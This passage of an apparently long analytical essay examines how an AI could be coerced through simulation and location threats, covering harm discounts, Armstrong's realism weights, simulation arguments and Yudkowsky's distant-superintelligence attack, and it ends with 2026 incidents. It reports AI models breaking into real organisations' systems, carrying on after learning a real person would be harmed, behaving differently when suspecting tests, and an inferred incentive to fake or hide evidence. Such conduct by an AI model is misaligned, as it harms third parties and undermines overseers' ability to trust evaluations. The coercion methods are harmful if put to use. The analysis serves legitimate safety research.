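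Counting identical copies only once would have an odd effect on rescues. If ten identical prisoners are having the same experience, freeing nine achieves nothing while the tenth is still suffering, so an AI that could free only nine would have no reason to free any.

Whichever side is right, a threatener can get around the rule by making the copies slightly different. If a simulated cell has twelve features, such as wall color and temperature, and each can take ten values, a trillion different cells are possible. Putting one copy in each would give every copy a different experience with little extra effort. The designer could extend the lower weight to near-copies, but would then have to decide how similar two victims must be for it to apply. Under a strict standard, victims in the trillion cells would keep their full weight, while a loose one might give less weight to ordinary people who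 happen to be alike. A standard in between could still help if it forced the threatener to find or create many different people instead of copying one file.

### Doubts about the AI's values

These rules all affect whether the AI gives in, but they may not prevent the threat, because the threatener may doubt the AI's indifference, as the aliens might doubt Fred's therapy. In a Center on Long-Term Risk post on surrogate goals, Tobias Baumann describes an agent that really adopts a new goal, but the threatener thinks it's a ruse and threatens the old goal anyway.

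Even a small doubt that the AI will refuse can make a threat worth attempting. If a ransom is worth $1 billion and an attempt costs $10,000, the threatener only needs to think the chance that the AI will pay is more than one in 100,000. An AI with a δ of zero would lose nothing by refusing, but the threatener might still torture the copies to prove that it was serious or because it had committed in advance to doing so.

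Making failed attempts more expensive would help. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it when she carries out her threat, a refusal costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She then profits only if he gives in more than about 71 percent of the time, rather than a third of the time. But an AI that hardly cares about simulated victims has little reason to use its resources to avenge them, though it might still retaliate to discourage threats that take up its time or cause it trouble.

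The discount might even provoke threateners. Baumann warns that when an agent changes its values in a way that makes threats less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish the change to discourage others like it. They would target what the agent cared about before the change. Once the AI exists, it's too late to deter its designers from giving it the discount, but a threatener might still harm people the designers care about as a warning to whoever builds the next AI. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive, and it also applies to firm commitments to refuse threats.

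### What evidence the AI could show

The AI could announce that it doesn't care about simulated people. This would be weak evidence, because an AI that did care would have the same reason to make that claim.

An AI's behavior when nobody is threatening it would be better evidence of how much it cares about simulated people. If it repeatedly passes up easy chances to help them, it probably doesn't care much, since an AI that did care would have to let them suffer to appear indifferent. A caring AI might still do this if it expected its apparent indifference to prevent much larger threats. A history of refusing threats is limited in a different way, because if the AI refuses when a thousand simulated copies are at stake, the threatener learns only that a thousand isn't enough, and may try a million.

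Inspection could provide stronger evidence. Baumann suggests that a threatener might be able to verify an AI's values by simulating it faithfully, and that designers could avoid doubts about whether a later change had worked by building the values in from the start. An AI with a harm discount would also want others to know about it, whereas an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who learns of it can threaten the goal.

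Letting a threatener run the AI would be dangerous, though. The threatener could privately try millions of threats until one worked, and it would also have the exact copies it needs for a location threat. An independent auditor whom the threatener trusted could run the tests instead. Giving the threatener only a description of the AI's training would be safer still, but less convincing, because training doesn't reliably produce the values that designers intend.

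Even perfect inspection doesn't always favor the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might see that the target will refuse, and so not make the threat. But it might commit to carrying out the threat, and the target might see this and give in. It isn't obvious which would happen. An AI whose δNh is below L avoids this problem, because it would rather refuse even if it knows the threatener will carry out the threat.

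How much the AI should reveal therefore depends on δ. If δ is zero, proof of the AI's values shows a threatener that threats to simulated victims can't work. If δ is positive but below the cost threshold, the proof shows that such threats can work but aren't worth making. If δ is above the threshold, a threatener who can estimate L can use the proof to calculate how many victims to create.

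## Discounting worlds in which the AI itself may be simulated

The harm discount works for an AI that knows it is outside the simulation. A location threat takes away that certainty, so the designer has to discount whole worlds instead.

### The boxed AI

In the best-known version of this problem, by Stuart Armstrong, the target is a human. Dave is talking through a text terminal to an AI that he keeps locked inside a computer, and he is about to leave without releasing it. The AI says that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. So far the AI has threatened only the copies, and Dave may not care about them. The AI then adds that it will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it, and it asks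 how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

One commenter thought Dave could be completely certain that he was not a copy, because the AI had only said it would create the copies and was still waiting for his answer. But a copy would read the same words in the same tense and wrongly reach the same conclusion. The argument works only if Dave would cut the power before the AI could run any copies. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander rules out this argument by changing the story so that the AI says it started a million copies five minutes ago. If Dave believes this and follows Elga's principle, the chance that he is a copy is 1,000,000 divided by 1,000,001, or 99.9999 percent.

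Alexander also suggests that identical copies might share a single consciousness, and that the AI could then capture most of it by making the simulated copies slightly different from the original. A reader objected that, on this view, building an exact replica on the moon of someone on Earth would instantly leave the original half as conscious. The threat doesn't depend on who is right, because it only requires Dave to be unsure which of the million and one people he is.

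Several commenters doubted that an AI could reconstruct a man's mind from a short conversation over a terminal. This is a good reason for Dave to be skeptical, but an AI would be an easier target because it is already software. Anyone who stole its code and memory could run exact copies of it.

A threatener without the AI's code would have to guess what to simulate. In *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of posts about agents that bargain without contact, Armstrong points out that such agents have only a statistical picture of each other, so they can't know that a particular unusual agent exists, and that unusual agents aren't very informative in simulations either. An unusual AI may therefore have little to fear from distant strangers, though this doesn't protect it from someone who has its code. Designers can't easily plan on their AI being unusual, because if many of them did so for the same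 reason, strangers could predict it.

### What Dave should compare

Let T be how bad Dave thinks his own torture would be, and E how bad he thinks it would be for the AI to escape. If he is a copy, refusing costs him T and agreeing costs nothing, since a simulated release button frees nobody. If he is the original, agreeing costs E and refusing costs nothing. With N copies, he is N times as likely to be a copy as to be the original, so he should agree when

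> NT > E

This has the same form as the rule for hostage threats without a discount, Nh > L. With a million copies, Dave should refuse only if the AI's escape would be at least a million times as bad as his own thousand years of torture.

But Dave's choice affects more than the room he is in. The copies reason exactly as he does, so whatever he decides, the original decides too. If he agrees, the AI escapes, even if he is a copy. If he cares about the outside world as well as his own fate, agreeing results in a harm of E for certain, while refusing results in a harm of at most T, however many copies there are. One commenter said that the problem reduces to whether Dave would accept torture to save the world from an unfriendly AI. If Dave also cares about the copies, he must again compare NT with E, because N people will suffer if everyone refuses.

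The number of copies therefore matters a great deal if the target considers its own choice in isolation, or if it cares about all the copies. The calculations below assume the first case, in which the target values what happens in whatever world it is in and treats its choice as affecting only that world.

### A choice between C and D

The LessWrong thread about Rolf Nelson's idea includes an example with only one copy. An agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is in a simulation. She knows that the only reason to simulate her would be to make the real agent choose C. Her payoffs are:

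| | If she is real | If she is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses C | −10 | +10 |
| She chooses D | +50 | −100 |

Without a discount, the expected utility of C is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and that of D is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. She therefore chooses C, so the threat succeeds if she is real.

The commenter who proposed the example then multiplied the simulated payoffs by 0.001. The expected utility of C falls to −5 + 0.005 = −4.995, and that of D rises to 25 − 0.05 = 24.95, so she chooses D. A much milder discount would have been enough. If *s* is the weight on simulated payoffs, the two options tie when

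> −10 + 10*s* = 50 − 100*s*

which gives *s* = 6/11, or about 0.545. Cutting the weight of the simulated case roughly in half is enough to make her refuse.

A mild discount works here because she is as likely to be real as simulated. If she is *k* times as likely to be simulated as real, the break-even weight is 6/(11*k*).

| Odds that she is simulated | Weight below which she chooses D | Her choice if the weight is 0.001 |
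|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.545 | D |
| 100 to 1 | 0.00545 | D |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.000545 | C |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.000000545 | C |

In Alexander's version of the boxed AI, the odds are a million to one, so the weight would have to be below about 0.00000055 to protect her. A weight of 0.001 no longer does, because the simulated case still counts a thousand times as much as the real one. At that weight, 546 copies are enough to defeat the defense.

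The threatener can also make the threat worse. In the example, by choosing D instead of C, the agent gains 60 if she is real and loses 110 if she is simulated. If the threatener doubles that loss, the break-even weight halves. Like the harm discount, a fixed weight above zero fails against enough copies or a severe enough threat.

### Armstrong's earlier barrier to trade

Armstrong's own proposal for weighting worlds grew out of an attempt to stop AIs from making deals with agents they can never meet. In Alexander's example of such a deal, two players in separate rooms each have a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can work out whether the other would keep a bargain, so they can cooperate without communicating. This is acausal trade, in which neither side's actions affect the other. Some of Armstrong's ideas for controlling AIs rely on setting them against each other, and he worried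 that acausal trade would undermine those ideas.

In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), Armstrong imagines two AIs that have no contact with each other. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can make one item of the kind it values or ten of the kind the other values. They reason identically, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. They cooperate, because each then gets ten items it values instead of one.

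Armstrong then changes what Clippy values. Let *p* be the number of paperclips and X the event that turns Clippy on, which is almost certain to happen. Clippy's new utility is

> *p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | not X)

The last term is the expected number of paperclips if the switch fails and Clippy never runs. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is running, so if the two cooperate, Stapley makes ten paperclips either way, and Clippy's new utility is 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise have existed, and its new utility is 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's utility, both AIs defect, because each now counts only the difference made by its being switched on.

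This subtraction doesn't work if Clippy is in a simulation. The switch is then part of the simulation, and whoever runs it can see whether Clippy came on and what it did, and can reward or punish Clippy for it. The subtraction doesn't remove these rewards and punishments, because they wouldn't have happened if Clippy had stayed off. Even if Clippy is only unsure whether it is in a simulation, it has a reason to do part of what possible simulators want. Armstrong regards this as acausal trade in effect, because the real Clippy would be acting on the wishes of agents who have no contact with its world.

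### Caring only about lawful worlds

Armstrong's answer in the 2017 series begins by changing what the AI values. The AI now values human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for some number of trillions of years, and has certain limits on how causes work and how fast information travels. Its utility is a constant in any other universe.

A constant utility has no effect on the AI's choices. If the AI's utility in some world will be 5 whatever it does, that world adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option. The AI therefore decides as if such worlds were impossible, even if it thinks it is probably in one.

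For this to help against a location threat, a "world" has to mean the surroundings the AI might be in, so that a simulated room counts as a separate world from the building where the computer stands. Otherwise the AI and all its copies would be in the same lawful universe, and the rule would treat them alike. The rule also has to depend on what a world is really like, since a copy's room may look exactly like the original's. Dave's copies live in a room with nothing outside it, in a simulation that will end when the torture does. Their world doesn't qualify because it won't last a trillion years.

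A threatener could still get around the rule with a simulation large, accurate and long-lasting enough to qualify. Armstrong accepts this, reasoning that such a simulation would be indistinguishable from the real world and that its simulated humans would be real moral subjects. It would also take vastly more resources to run than a simulated room.

An odd side effect of the strict rule is that the AI may act on an explanation it considers less likely. Suppose a booming voice comes from every electron in the universe. The AI might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that it lives in a world where such things happen, and only a 10⁻³⁰ chance that ordinary physics would produce the voice by a quantum fluke. The first explanation is far more likely, but if it is true, nothing the AI does matters to its utility. The AI will therefore act as if the voice were a fluke, no matter how much evidence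 it sees to the contrary.

### Weighting worlds by how realistic they are

To avoid making the AI this incompetent, Armstrong replaces the strict rule with a graded one. He multiplies the AI's utility in each world *w* by a realism weight *r*(*w*), which is close to 1 for a very plausible world and much lower, but still above zero, for a world that is full of miracles or clearly a simulation.

Suppose *r* is 0.001 for the world with the voice. Before the AI hears anything, that world has a probability of one in a million. Its combined weight is therefore one in a billion, and the AI can safely ignore it. Once the AI hears the voice, the only alternative is the fluke, whose weight of 10⁻³⁰ is far smaller than one in a billion, so the AI now takes the voice seriously.

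The realism weight thus matters only while the AI is comparing realistic worlds with unrealistic ones. If every world it thinks possible has an *r* of 0.001, the weight cancels out, and the AI behaves as it would if *r* were 1. A copy that becomes certain it is a copy will therefore give in to the threatener. This helps the threatener only if the original becomes equally certain that it is a copy, because the threatener needs the original to give in.

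### Why a fixed weight works like a change in beliefs

Armstrong notes that if the AI can't affect *r*, weighting worlds by realism is equivalent to changing the AI's prior probabilities, meaning the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence. The proof is short. Let P(*w*) be the probability the AI gives to world *w*, and U(*a*, *w*) its utility if it takes action *a* there. It chooses the action that maximizes

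> Σ P(*w*) *r*(*w*) U(*a*, *w*)

where Σ means a sum over all possible worlds. Let Z be the sum of P(*w*)*r*(*w*) over the same worlds, and define a new set of probabilities:

> P′(*w*) = P(*w*) *r*(*w*) / Z

These add up to 1, as probabilities must. An ordinary AI with probabilities P′ and no realism weight maximizes

> Σ P′(*w*) U(*a*, *w*) = (1/Z) Σ P(*w*) *r*(*w*) U(*a*, *w*)

Z is positive and the same for every action, so dividing by it doesn't change which action is best, and the two AIs always make the same choice.

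They also continue to agree as they learn. When an AI gets new evidence, it multiplies each world's probability by how likely the evidence was in that world, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It makes no difference whether the AI multiplies by *r* before or after this step.

In the C and D example, both probabilities are 0.5 and the weights are 1 and 0.001, so Z is 0.5005. The new probability of being simulated is 0.0005/0.5005, or about 0.1 percent. C then has an expected utility of about −9.98 and D about 49.85. These values differ from the earlier ones, but D's is still higher.

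Someone watching the agent choose D therefore can't tell whether she doubts that she is simulated or just cares less about that case. But the difference matters to a designer, because an AI with a realism weight can still report a 50 percent chance that it is simulated, while an AI with altered beliefs would report 0.1 percent. If people will rely on the AI's estimates for other purposes, the realism weight is the better way to get the same behavior.

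### Keeping the simulated worlds small in total

The equivalence also clarifies how the weight can fail against many copies. Suppose that, after weighting, the AI treats realistic worlds as a thousand times as probable as simulated ones, and then receives a location threat. If the threatener sends the same message to a million simulated copies and one original, the message is a million times as common in simulations. The odds go from a thousand to one in favor of reality to a thousand to one against, and the AI gives in.

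Armstrong advises making the total probability of all realistic worlds much higher than that of all simulated ones, and ensuring that generic events don't change the ratio much. A location threat is the sort of event that could. One way to follow this advice would be to give all the copies a fixed combined weight and divide it among them. If a million copies together count for 0.001 of the original, each one counts for a billionth. In the C and D example, the agent would then choose D however many copies there were.

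The threatener could still make the threat more severe. With a combined weight of 0.001, the agent gives in once choosing D instead of C would lower a simulated agent's utility by more than 60,000. Armstrong therefore recommends that utility have an upper bound, and that the AI be able to get close to it fairly easily, for example to within 10 percent. Utility also needs a lower bound if the AI is to resist threats as well as promises.

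Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the AI gives its simulated copies a combined weight of 0.001. Nothing that happens to the copies can then shift its calculation by more than 0.001. If the AI can reach 0.9 in the real world, it has far more to lose there than in any simulation. But if the best it could achieve in the real world were 0.0005, a simulator who promised it a utility of 1 could still persuade it to comply. The AI also remains vulnerable to small demands, because it will give up anything in the real world worth less than 0.001 if the threat to the copies is severe enough.

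### When the AI can change the weight

The equivalence holds only if the AI's actions can't change *r*. Armstrong states this condition but doesn't say what would happen without it, so what follows is an inference from his formula.

Suppose an AI expects its world to turn out very badly, with a utility of −100, and *r* is 1. It could save lives and raise the utility to −50. Or it could make the world look like a simulation, for example by producing strange physical effects near the instruments used to judge realism. If this lowers *r* to 0.001, the world's discounted utility is only −0.1. The AI gains 99.9 by making the world look simulated and only 50 by saving lives, so it chooses the first option, even though this helps nobody.

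In a good world, the AI would have the opposite incentive. If a world has a utility of 100 but its oddities have lowered *r* to 0.001, the AI could gain 99.9 by hiding those oddities. Its designers might then never learn of evidence that they live in a simulation.

These incentives depend on where the designer put zero on the utility scale. Normally this doesn't matter, because adding 200 to every utility raises the expected utility of every action by the same amount. This remains true with a fixed *r*, but if the AI can change *r*, the addition can change which action it prefers. The bad world's −100 becomes 100, so leaving the world alone is worth 100, making it look unreal is worth 0.1, and the AI no longer has an incentive to fake miracles. No change in prior probabilities could make the AI's choices depend on the zero point, so the AI is no longer equivalent to one with different beliefs.

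A designer could avoid the problem by basing *r* only on a world's laws and on its history before the AI was switched on, neither of which the AI can change. The AI's later observations would still affect the probability it assigned to each world, but not the weights.

Armstrong's own condition that a universe will last for trillions of years would fail this test, because the AI might be able to influence how long its universe lasts. Under the strict rule, an AI that expected a utility of −100 would gain by ending its universe early, if it found a way to do so and the constant for universes that don't qualify was above −100. It would be safer to require only that the universe's laws allow it to last that long.

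### The costs Armstrong accepts

Armstrong says that any rule that stops the AI from acting as if it were in a simulation will lead to a worse outcome if it is in one. In the C and D example, a simulated agent who discounts her own situation chooses D and gets −100 instead of 10. Without the discount, the expected utility of D was 25 lower than that of C, and a designer who gave simulated outcomes full weight would regard this difference as the utility given up for the protection.

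Discounting these worlds could harm people as well as the AI. If the AI is in a simulation, then so, probably, are the people who built it and everyone they wanted it to help. Suppose the simulation's operators threaten to flood a city unless the AI shuts down a factory. An AI with a low enough realism weight for such worlds would keep the factory running as long as it thought there was some chance its world was real, and the people in the city would drown. How much a designer should worry about this depends on how likely it is that our own world is a simulation.

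The graded weight also reduces the problem with miracles but does not remove it. The AI would still respond slowly to the first signs that its world was strange, because it would favor ordinary explanations until the evidence overcame the weight. With an *r* of 0.001, the evidence would have to be a thousand times as strong as an AI without the weight would need.

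## Telling a simulation from base reality

A realism weight is only as good as the AI's estimate of how simulated each possible world is. Glitches may reveal a crude simulation, but a careful simulator would leave none, and the real world can look strange for ordinary reasons. An AI that can't tell by looking has to rely on general arguments about how many simulations there are and how many contain someone in its position.

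### Bostrom's simulation argument

The best-known argument of this kind is one that Bostrom published in 2003. Let f be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to acquire enormous computing power, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those civilizations runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, then among all people with lives like ours,

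> fraction simulated = fN / (fN + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand gets that far and runs a million ancestor simulations, fN is 1,000, and 99.9 percent of such people are simulated. The simulated fraction is small only if fN is well below 1, which requires that almost no civilizations reach this stage or that those that do run hardly any ancestor simulations. Otherwise, Bostrom concluded, we are almost certainly living in a simulation. His argument doesn't settle which of these three possibilities is true. Chalmers puts the chance that we are simulated above 25 percent.

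Bostrom adds an indifference principle to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that you are. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction *x* of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should be *x*. Unlike Elga's principle, Bostrom's also covers people with different homes and memories, provided that the differences give no clue to who is simulated.

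An AI has fewer ways to resist this argument than a person does. A person can reply that no computer could be conscious, so a conscious being can't be simulated. An AI can't use that reply because it is already a program, and its code would run the same way in a simulation as in base reality. It could still doubt that anyone would use the computing power needed to give it convincing surroundings.

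### What a simulated observer may know

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the usual version of the argument fails because it requires people to ignore much of what they know. Suppose he accepts the ordinary scientific picture of the world and expects his descendants to run ancestor simulations. He draws a map of the world, starting with what he can see, including the books on his shelf. His descendants will have no record of those books, so their simulations won't include them. His map then shows many simulated people but only one person with his books, so he knows he is that person.

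Carlsmith doesn't think this is a good reason to feel safe. He imagines a scientist who enters a room where a scanner will create nine simulated people with exactly her experiences. She should be about 90 percent confident that she is simulated. If the scanner gets only the random specks of light in her visual field wrong, it would be silly for her to point to a speck and conclude that she must be real. The books give Carlsmith the same kind of evidence.

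In a stranger case, a government allows simulations only of squid-people with tentacles, so the man's hands suggest that he isn't simulated. Carlsmith thinks that a good simulation argument should treat all these cases alike, and that the indifference principle doesn't explain how. To conclude that he is probably simulated, the man has to keep his beliefs about how many simulations there are while giving up his beliefs about what they contain.

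His repair starts from the probabilities a person should assign before seeing anything. Suppose there is one real 21st century and nine simulated ones, and exactly one of the ten contains his bookshelf. The books are no likelier to be in the real century than in any particular simulated one, so the ten possibilities start out equally probable, and seeing the books doesn't change that. Given that the world has this structure, he can be at most 10 percent confident that he is in the real century.

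This version depends on judging which possible worlds are similar enough to deserve similar starting probabilities, and Carlsmith has no precise rule for that. A large number of simulations can also outweigh this judgment. If someone thinks their observations are ten times less likely on a given simulated planet than on a real one, but there are a thousand simulated planets for each real one, the odds still favor simulation by a hundred to one.

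Under this argument, an AI can't reasonably be confident both that simulated copies of its situation vastly outnumber the original and that its own situation is the original. It can still be confident that its situation is the original if it doubts that the copies exist.

Suppose a stranger claims to have made a million copies of an AI, and the AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he has. If he has, the AI is almost certainly a copy, so it might put its chance of being one at just under 1 percent. Some philosophers hold instead that we should favor possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in our position they contain, a rule called the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, the odds that the AI is a copy become 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,000 to 1, even though the stranger may have no way to make copies.

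Carlsmith is sympathetic to the self-indication assumption but worries that it leads to a Pascal's mugging of beliefs, in which the hypothesis with the most observers always wins. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers. An AI's designer can't avoid it, because the AI needs some way to respond to strangers who claim to have copied it, and an AI that follows the self-indication assumption is very easy to threaten.

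An AI in a simulation may also have learned its science from the simulation. Its knowledge of computer chips describes the world around it, and base reality could be quite different. Carlsmith finds it odd to be confident both that one is simulated and that one's physics is right about the world outside. A copy therefore can't use the local price of computing to estimate how many copies its simulator could run.

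None of this helps much against a thief who runs copies of the AI from its own code, because the AI would have no evidence to tell whether it is the original or a copy. In that case, Carlsmith too would divide his confidence roughly evenly between being the original and being each of the copies.

### Changing an AI's most probable environment

Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an attacker that, unlike a thief who has to get hold of the AI's code, never comes near its target. A superintelligence in a distant part of the universe runs simulations of the sorts of AI that young civilizations tend to build. If it runs enough of them, and a local AI can't tell by introspection that it isn't one of the simulated AIs, then the most probable explanation of the local AI's observations is that it is in one of those simulations. The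 superintelligence can then decide what is true in the local AI's most probable environment.

Telling a simulation from base reality matters most for an AI whose values refer to the causes of its observations. For example, an AI that is supposed to do what its programmers mean observes only keystrokes, not the programmers themselves. It works out who typed them and tries to serve that person's real wishes. If the keystrokes most probably come from a distant simulator, "the programmers" will most probably be whatever the simulator has put behind the keyboard. The AI will then serve that instead, without anyone having threatened it.

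No signal passes between the superintelligence and the local AI. The local AI does the damage itself by imagining the superintelligence, predicting that it would run many copies of the local AI, and changing its own beliefs to match. The superintelligence may see its decision as linked to that prediction, which gives it a reason to run the copies. It would prefer that the local AI expect the copies without having to run them. But simulating an early AI takes few resources compared with everything that AI might one day control, so the superintelligence might run the copies to gain influence over those resources.

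Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about what causes its observations, and counts itself among the things that a simulator might be running.
- It expects distant superintelligences to reason in this linked way and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- A change in its beliefs about its surroundings can change what its values tell it to do.

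Designers control the third condition most directly. An AI that stops whenever a certain input switches on will stop when its designers switch it on, whatever it believes about who they are. Yudkowsky is wary of designs that could lead to catastrophe through the AI's beliefs alone, without a check of this kind. He would also prefer most AIs not to think about distant superintelligences, and would want an alarm to sound if they started to. One commenter on Arbital thought this was futile, since humans can imagine such scenarios and a sophisticated AI will too.

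### Christiano's doubts

Yudkowsky credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with noticing the security problem, but Christiano doubts that a well-made AI would be so easily convinced. *We can imagine two regimes* (Christiano, 2015) separates a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people correct them. Correcting them is still demanding, because the mistakes could affect all of the AI's prediction systems at once and last until someone steps in.

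In the strong form, the AI is, say, 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano regards this as a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation should have learned to stop predicting it.

He blames the habit of dividing confidence evenly among all the observers one might be, which he calls "a critical learning failure". He contrasts this with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that weighs every computable way of predicting its observations. Some quite simple predictors reject the simulation argument, so AIXI always gives them some weight. AIXI might be 50 percent or 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation, but a distant superintelligence couldn't make it arbitrarily confident by running more copies.

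Yudkowsky replied that the AI's belief might be true. If the AI correctly predicts that a superintelligence will run millions of copies, the copies exist and most AIs in its position are simulated. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one, and a superintelligence that knew about the safeguard would have a reason to make the belief true.

This is a good objection to calling the belief false, but Christiano's remedy can work without that claim. An AI that learns to act on whatever has predicted well in the past will keep serving the people around it, even if a million copies do the same and are wrong about where they are. The superintelligence can't break this habit by giving its copies the same memories, because the copies will then have the same habit. In effect, the AI has learned a low realism weight. The danger comes before the AI has learned this, when a single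 mistake might be too serious to correct.

### The cost of each mistake

An example shows what happens when the AI's judgment is wrong. An AI controls the gate of a dam above a town of 1,000 people. In a storm, the town will flood unless the AI opens the gate. The AI then gets a message that its whole world is a simulation and that the operator will kill 5,000 simulated people if the gate opens. The AI thinks the message is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, the AI is in base reality and the sender is powerless.

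| | Deaths in base reality | Deaths in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0 | 5,000 |
| Keep it shut | 1,000 | 0 |

Without a realism weight, the AI expects 2,500 deaths if it opens the gate and 500 if it doesn't, so it keeps the gate shut. If it gives the simulated world a weight of 0.001, the 2,500 deaths count as only 2.5, and it opens the gate.

Now suppose the threatener builds the simulation so well that it passes the AI's test of realism and gets a weight of 1. The AI then counts the threatened harm in full and keeps the gate shut. If the AI is a copy, nobody in the simulation dies. But the original has the same evidence and makes the same choice, so 1,000 real people drown.

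The opposite mistake can drown the same people even without a threat. Suppose the AI receives no message, but opening the gate would waste electricity that it values as much as ten lives. An attacker who wants the town to flood tampers with the dam's instruments so that clocks run backward and water seems to flow uphill. The AI becomes 99.9 percent sure that it is in a simulation. If it multiplies harms inside simulations by 0.001, each person in the town gets an average weight of about 0.002. The 1,000 deaths then count as about two, so the AI keeps the gate shut to save the electricity.

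A realism weight doesn't have this effect, because it discounts the electricity and the deaths equally, so saving the town still counts a hundred times as much as the electricity. The AI opens the gate no matter how sure it is that its world is simulated. A designer who uses both discounts should therefore never apply the harm discount to the AI's own surroundings. Under the operator rule, this exception has to be explicit, because everyone around a simulated AI is a computation that another agent is running.

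The realism weight is more vulnerable when an attacker combines strange readings with a threat. In the example with the message, the AI opens the gate unless the odds that it is in a simulation exceed 200 to 1. The tampering could raise those odds, and it could also make the AI's best account of base reality look so strange that the world it describes gets a weight of 0.001 too. Both columns of the table then shrink equally, and odds of 1 to 1 are enough to keep the gate shut.

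The AI would be safer if it considered that it may be in base reality and someone has hacked its instruments. That world obeys the known laws of physics, so it deserves a weight close to 1 however strange the readings are. Designers probably have more reason to prepare for this attack than for a perfect simulation, because making the real world look fake may only require hacking a few sensors, while passing off a simulation as real takes a lot of computing power and probably access to the AI's code.

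### Language models that suspect a test

Developers often test language models in invented scenarios, and several recent experiments examine how models behave when they think they are being tested. Such a test differs from a simulated world because the model runs on ordinary hardware in base reality, and the people in the scenario are usually text, with no minds that could suffer. A model that correctly recognizes a test can reasonably conclude that its actions won't hurt anyone. It may also behave better because it expects to be graded, regardless of whether the victims are real. The experiments are therefore evidence about how a model's beliefs affect its behavior, but not about how an AI would respond to a location threat.

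Some of the best evidence comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet.

In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments on what had driven the models. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, changed what it had just read or thought, and counted how often it carried on. One unreleased research model had originally stopped when it recognized a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. They then wrote the beginning of its next piece of reasoning for it:

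| Opening the researchers wrote | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| The setting is real | 100 percent |
| Neutral | 14 percent |
| The setting is simulated | 0 percent |

Inserting words into a model's reasoning is a crude way to change a belief, and the model may have treated them partly as an instruction. But the researchers got a similar result by changing only the evidence. When they replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped.

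Another model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved differently. At one point in its incident, evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, much the same as without the evidence. It gave up its original plan only when told outright, in a line of text, that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 percent of runs. A model's statements about its surroundings are therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs.

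In another incident that summer, at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the institute found 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 of 122 runs, and no evidence that anyone was harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation offline, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs, even though it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person when asked separately.

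Järviniemi and colleagues also distinguish between suspecting a simulation and suspecting an alignment test. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, because it thinks there are no victims, but better if it suspects that someone is testing its alignment. They ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 carried out a forbidden attack in 60 percent of runs and considered in only 2 percent that this might be an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models attacked in 1 percent of runs or fewer but suspected a test much more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and attacked in 32 percent.

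These comparisons are between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of either suspicion. Models may also be trying to please the people studying them, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes for some apparently strategic behavior. Anthropic's experiment with the research model is stronger evidence that belief affects behavior, because it used the same model throughout and changed only the text.

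### Why the AI may be a poor judge

The incidents also suggest that an AI can be a poor judge of its surroundings when the answer affects its task. In the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 treated what it saw after its actions as a sign of the real internet only 1 percent of the time. Separate instances of Mythos 5, shown the same material piece by piece, judged 79 percent of it to be real. In the AISI experiments, the model sometimes argued that its surroundings must be synthetic because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. It also cited the agreement of independent websites about the date, although one would expect them to agree in the real world.

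A designer could have a separate instance of the AI, with no task to finish, estimate how realistic its world is. The estimate would still sometimes be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal traffic, which was ordinary work rather than testing. A harm discount that covered the AI's own surroundings would take effect in such cases even without an attacker.

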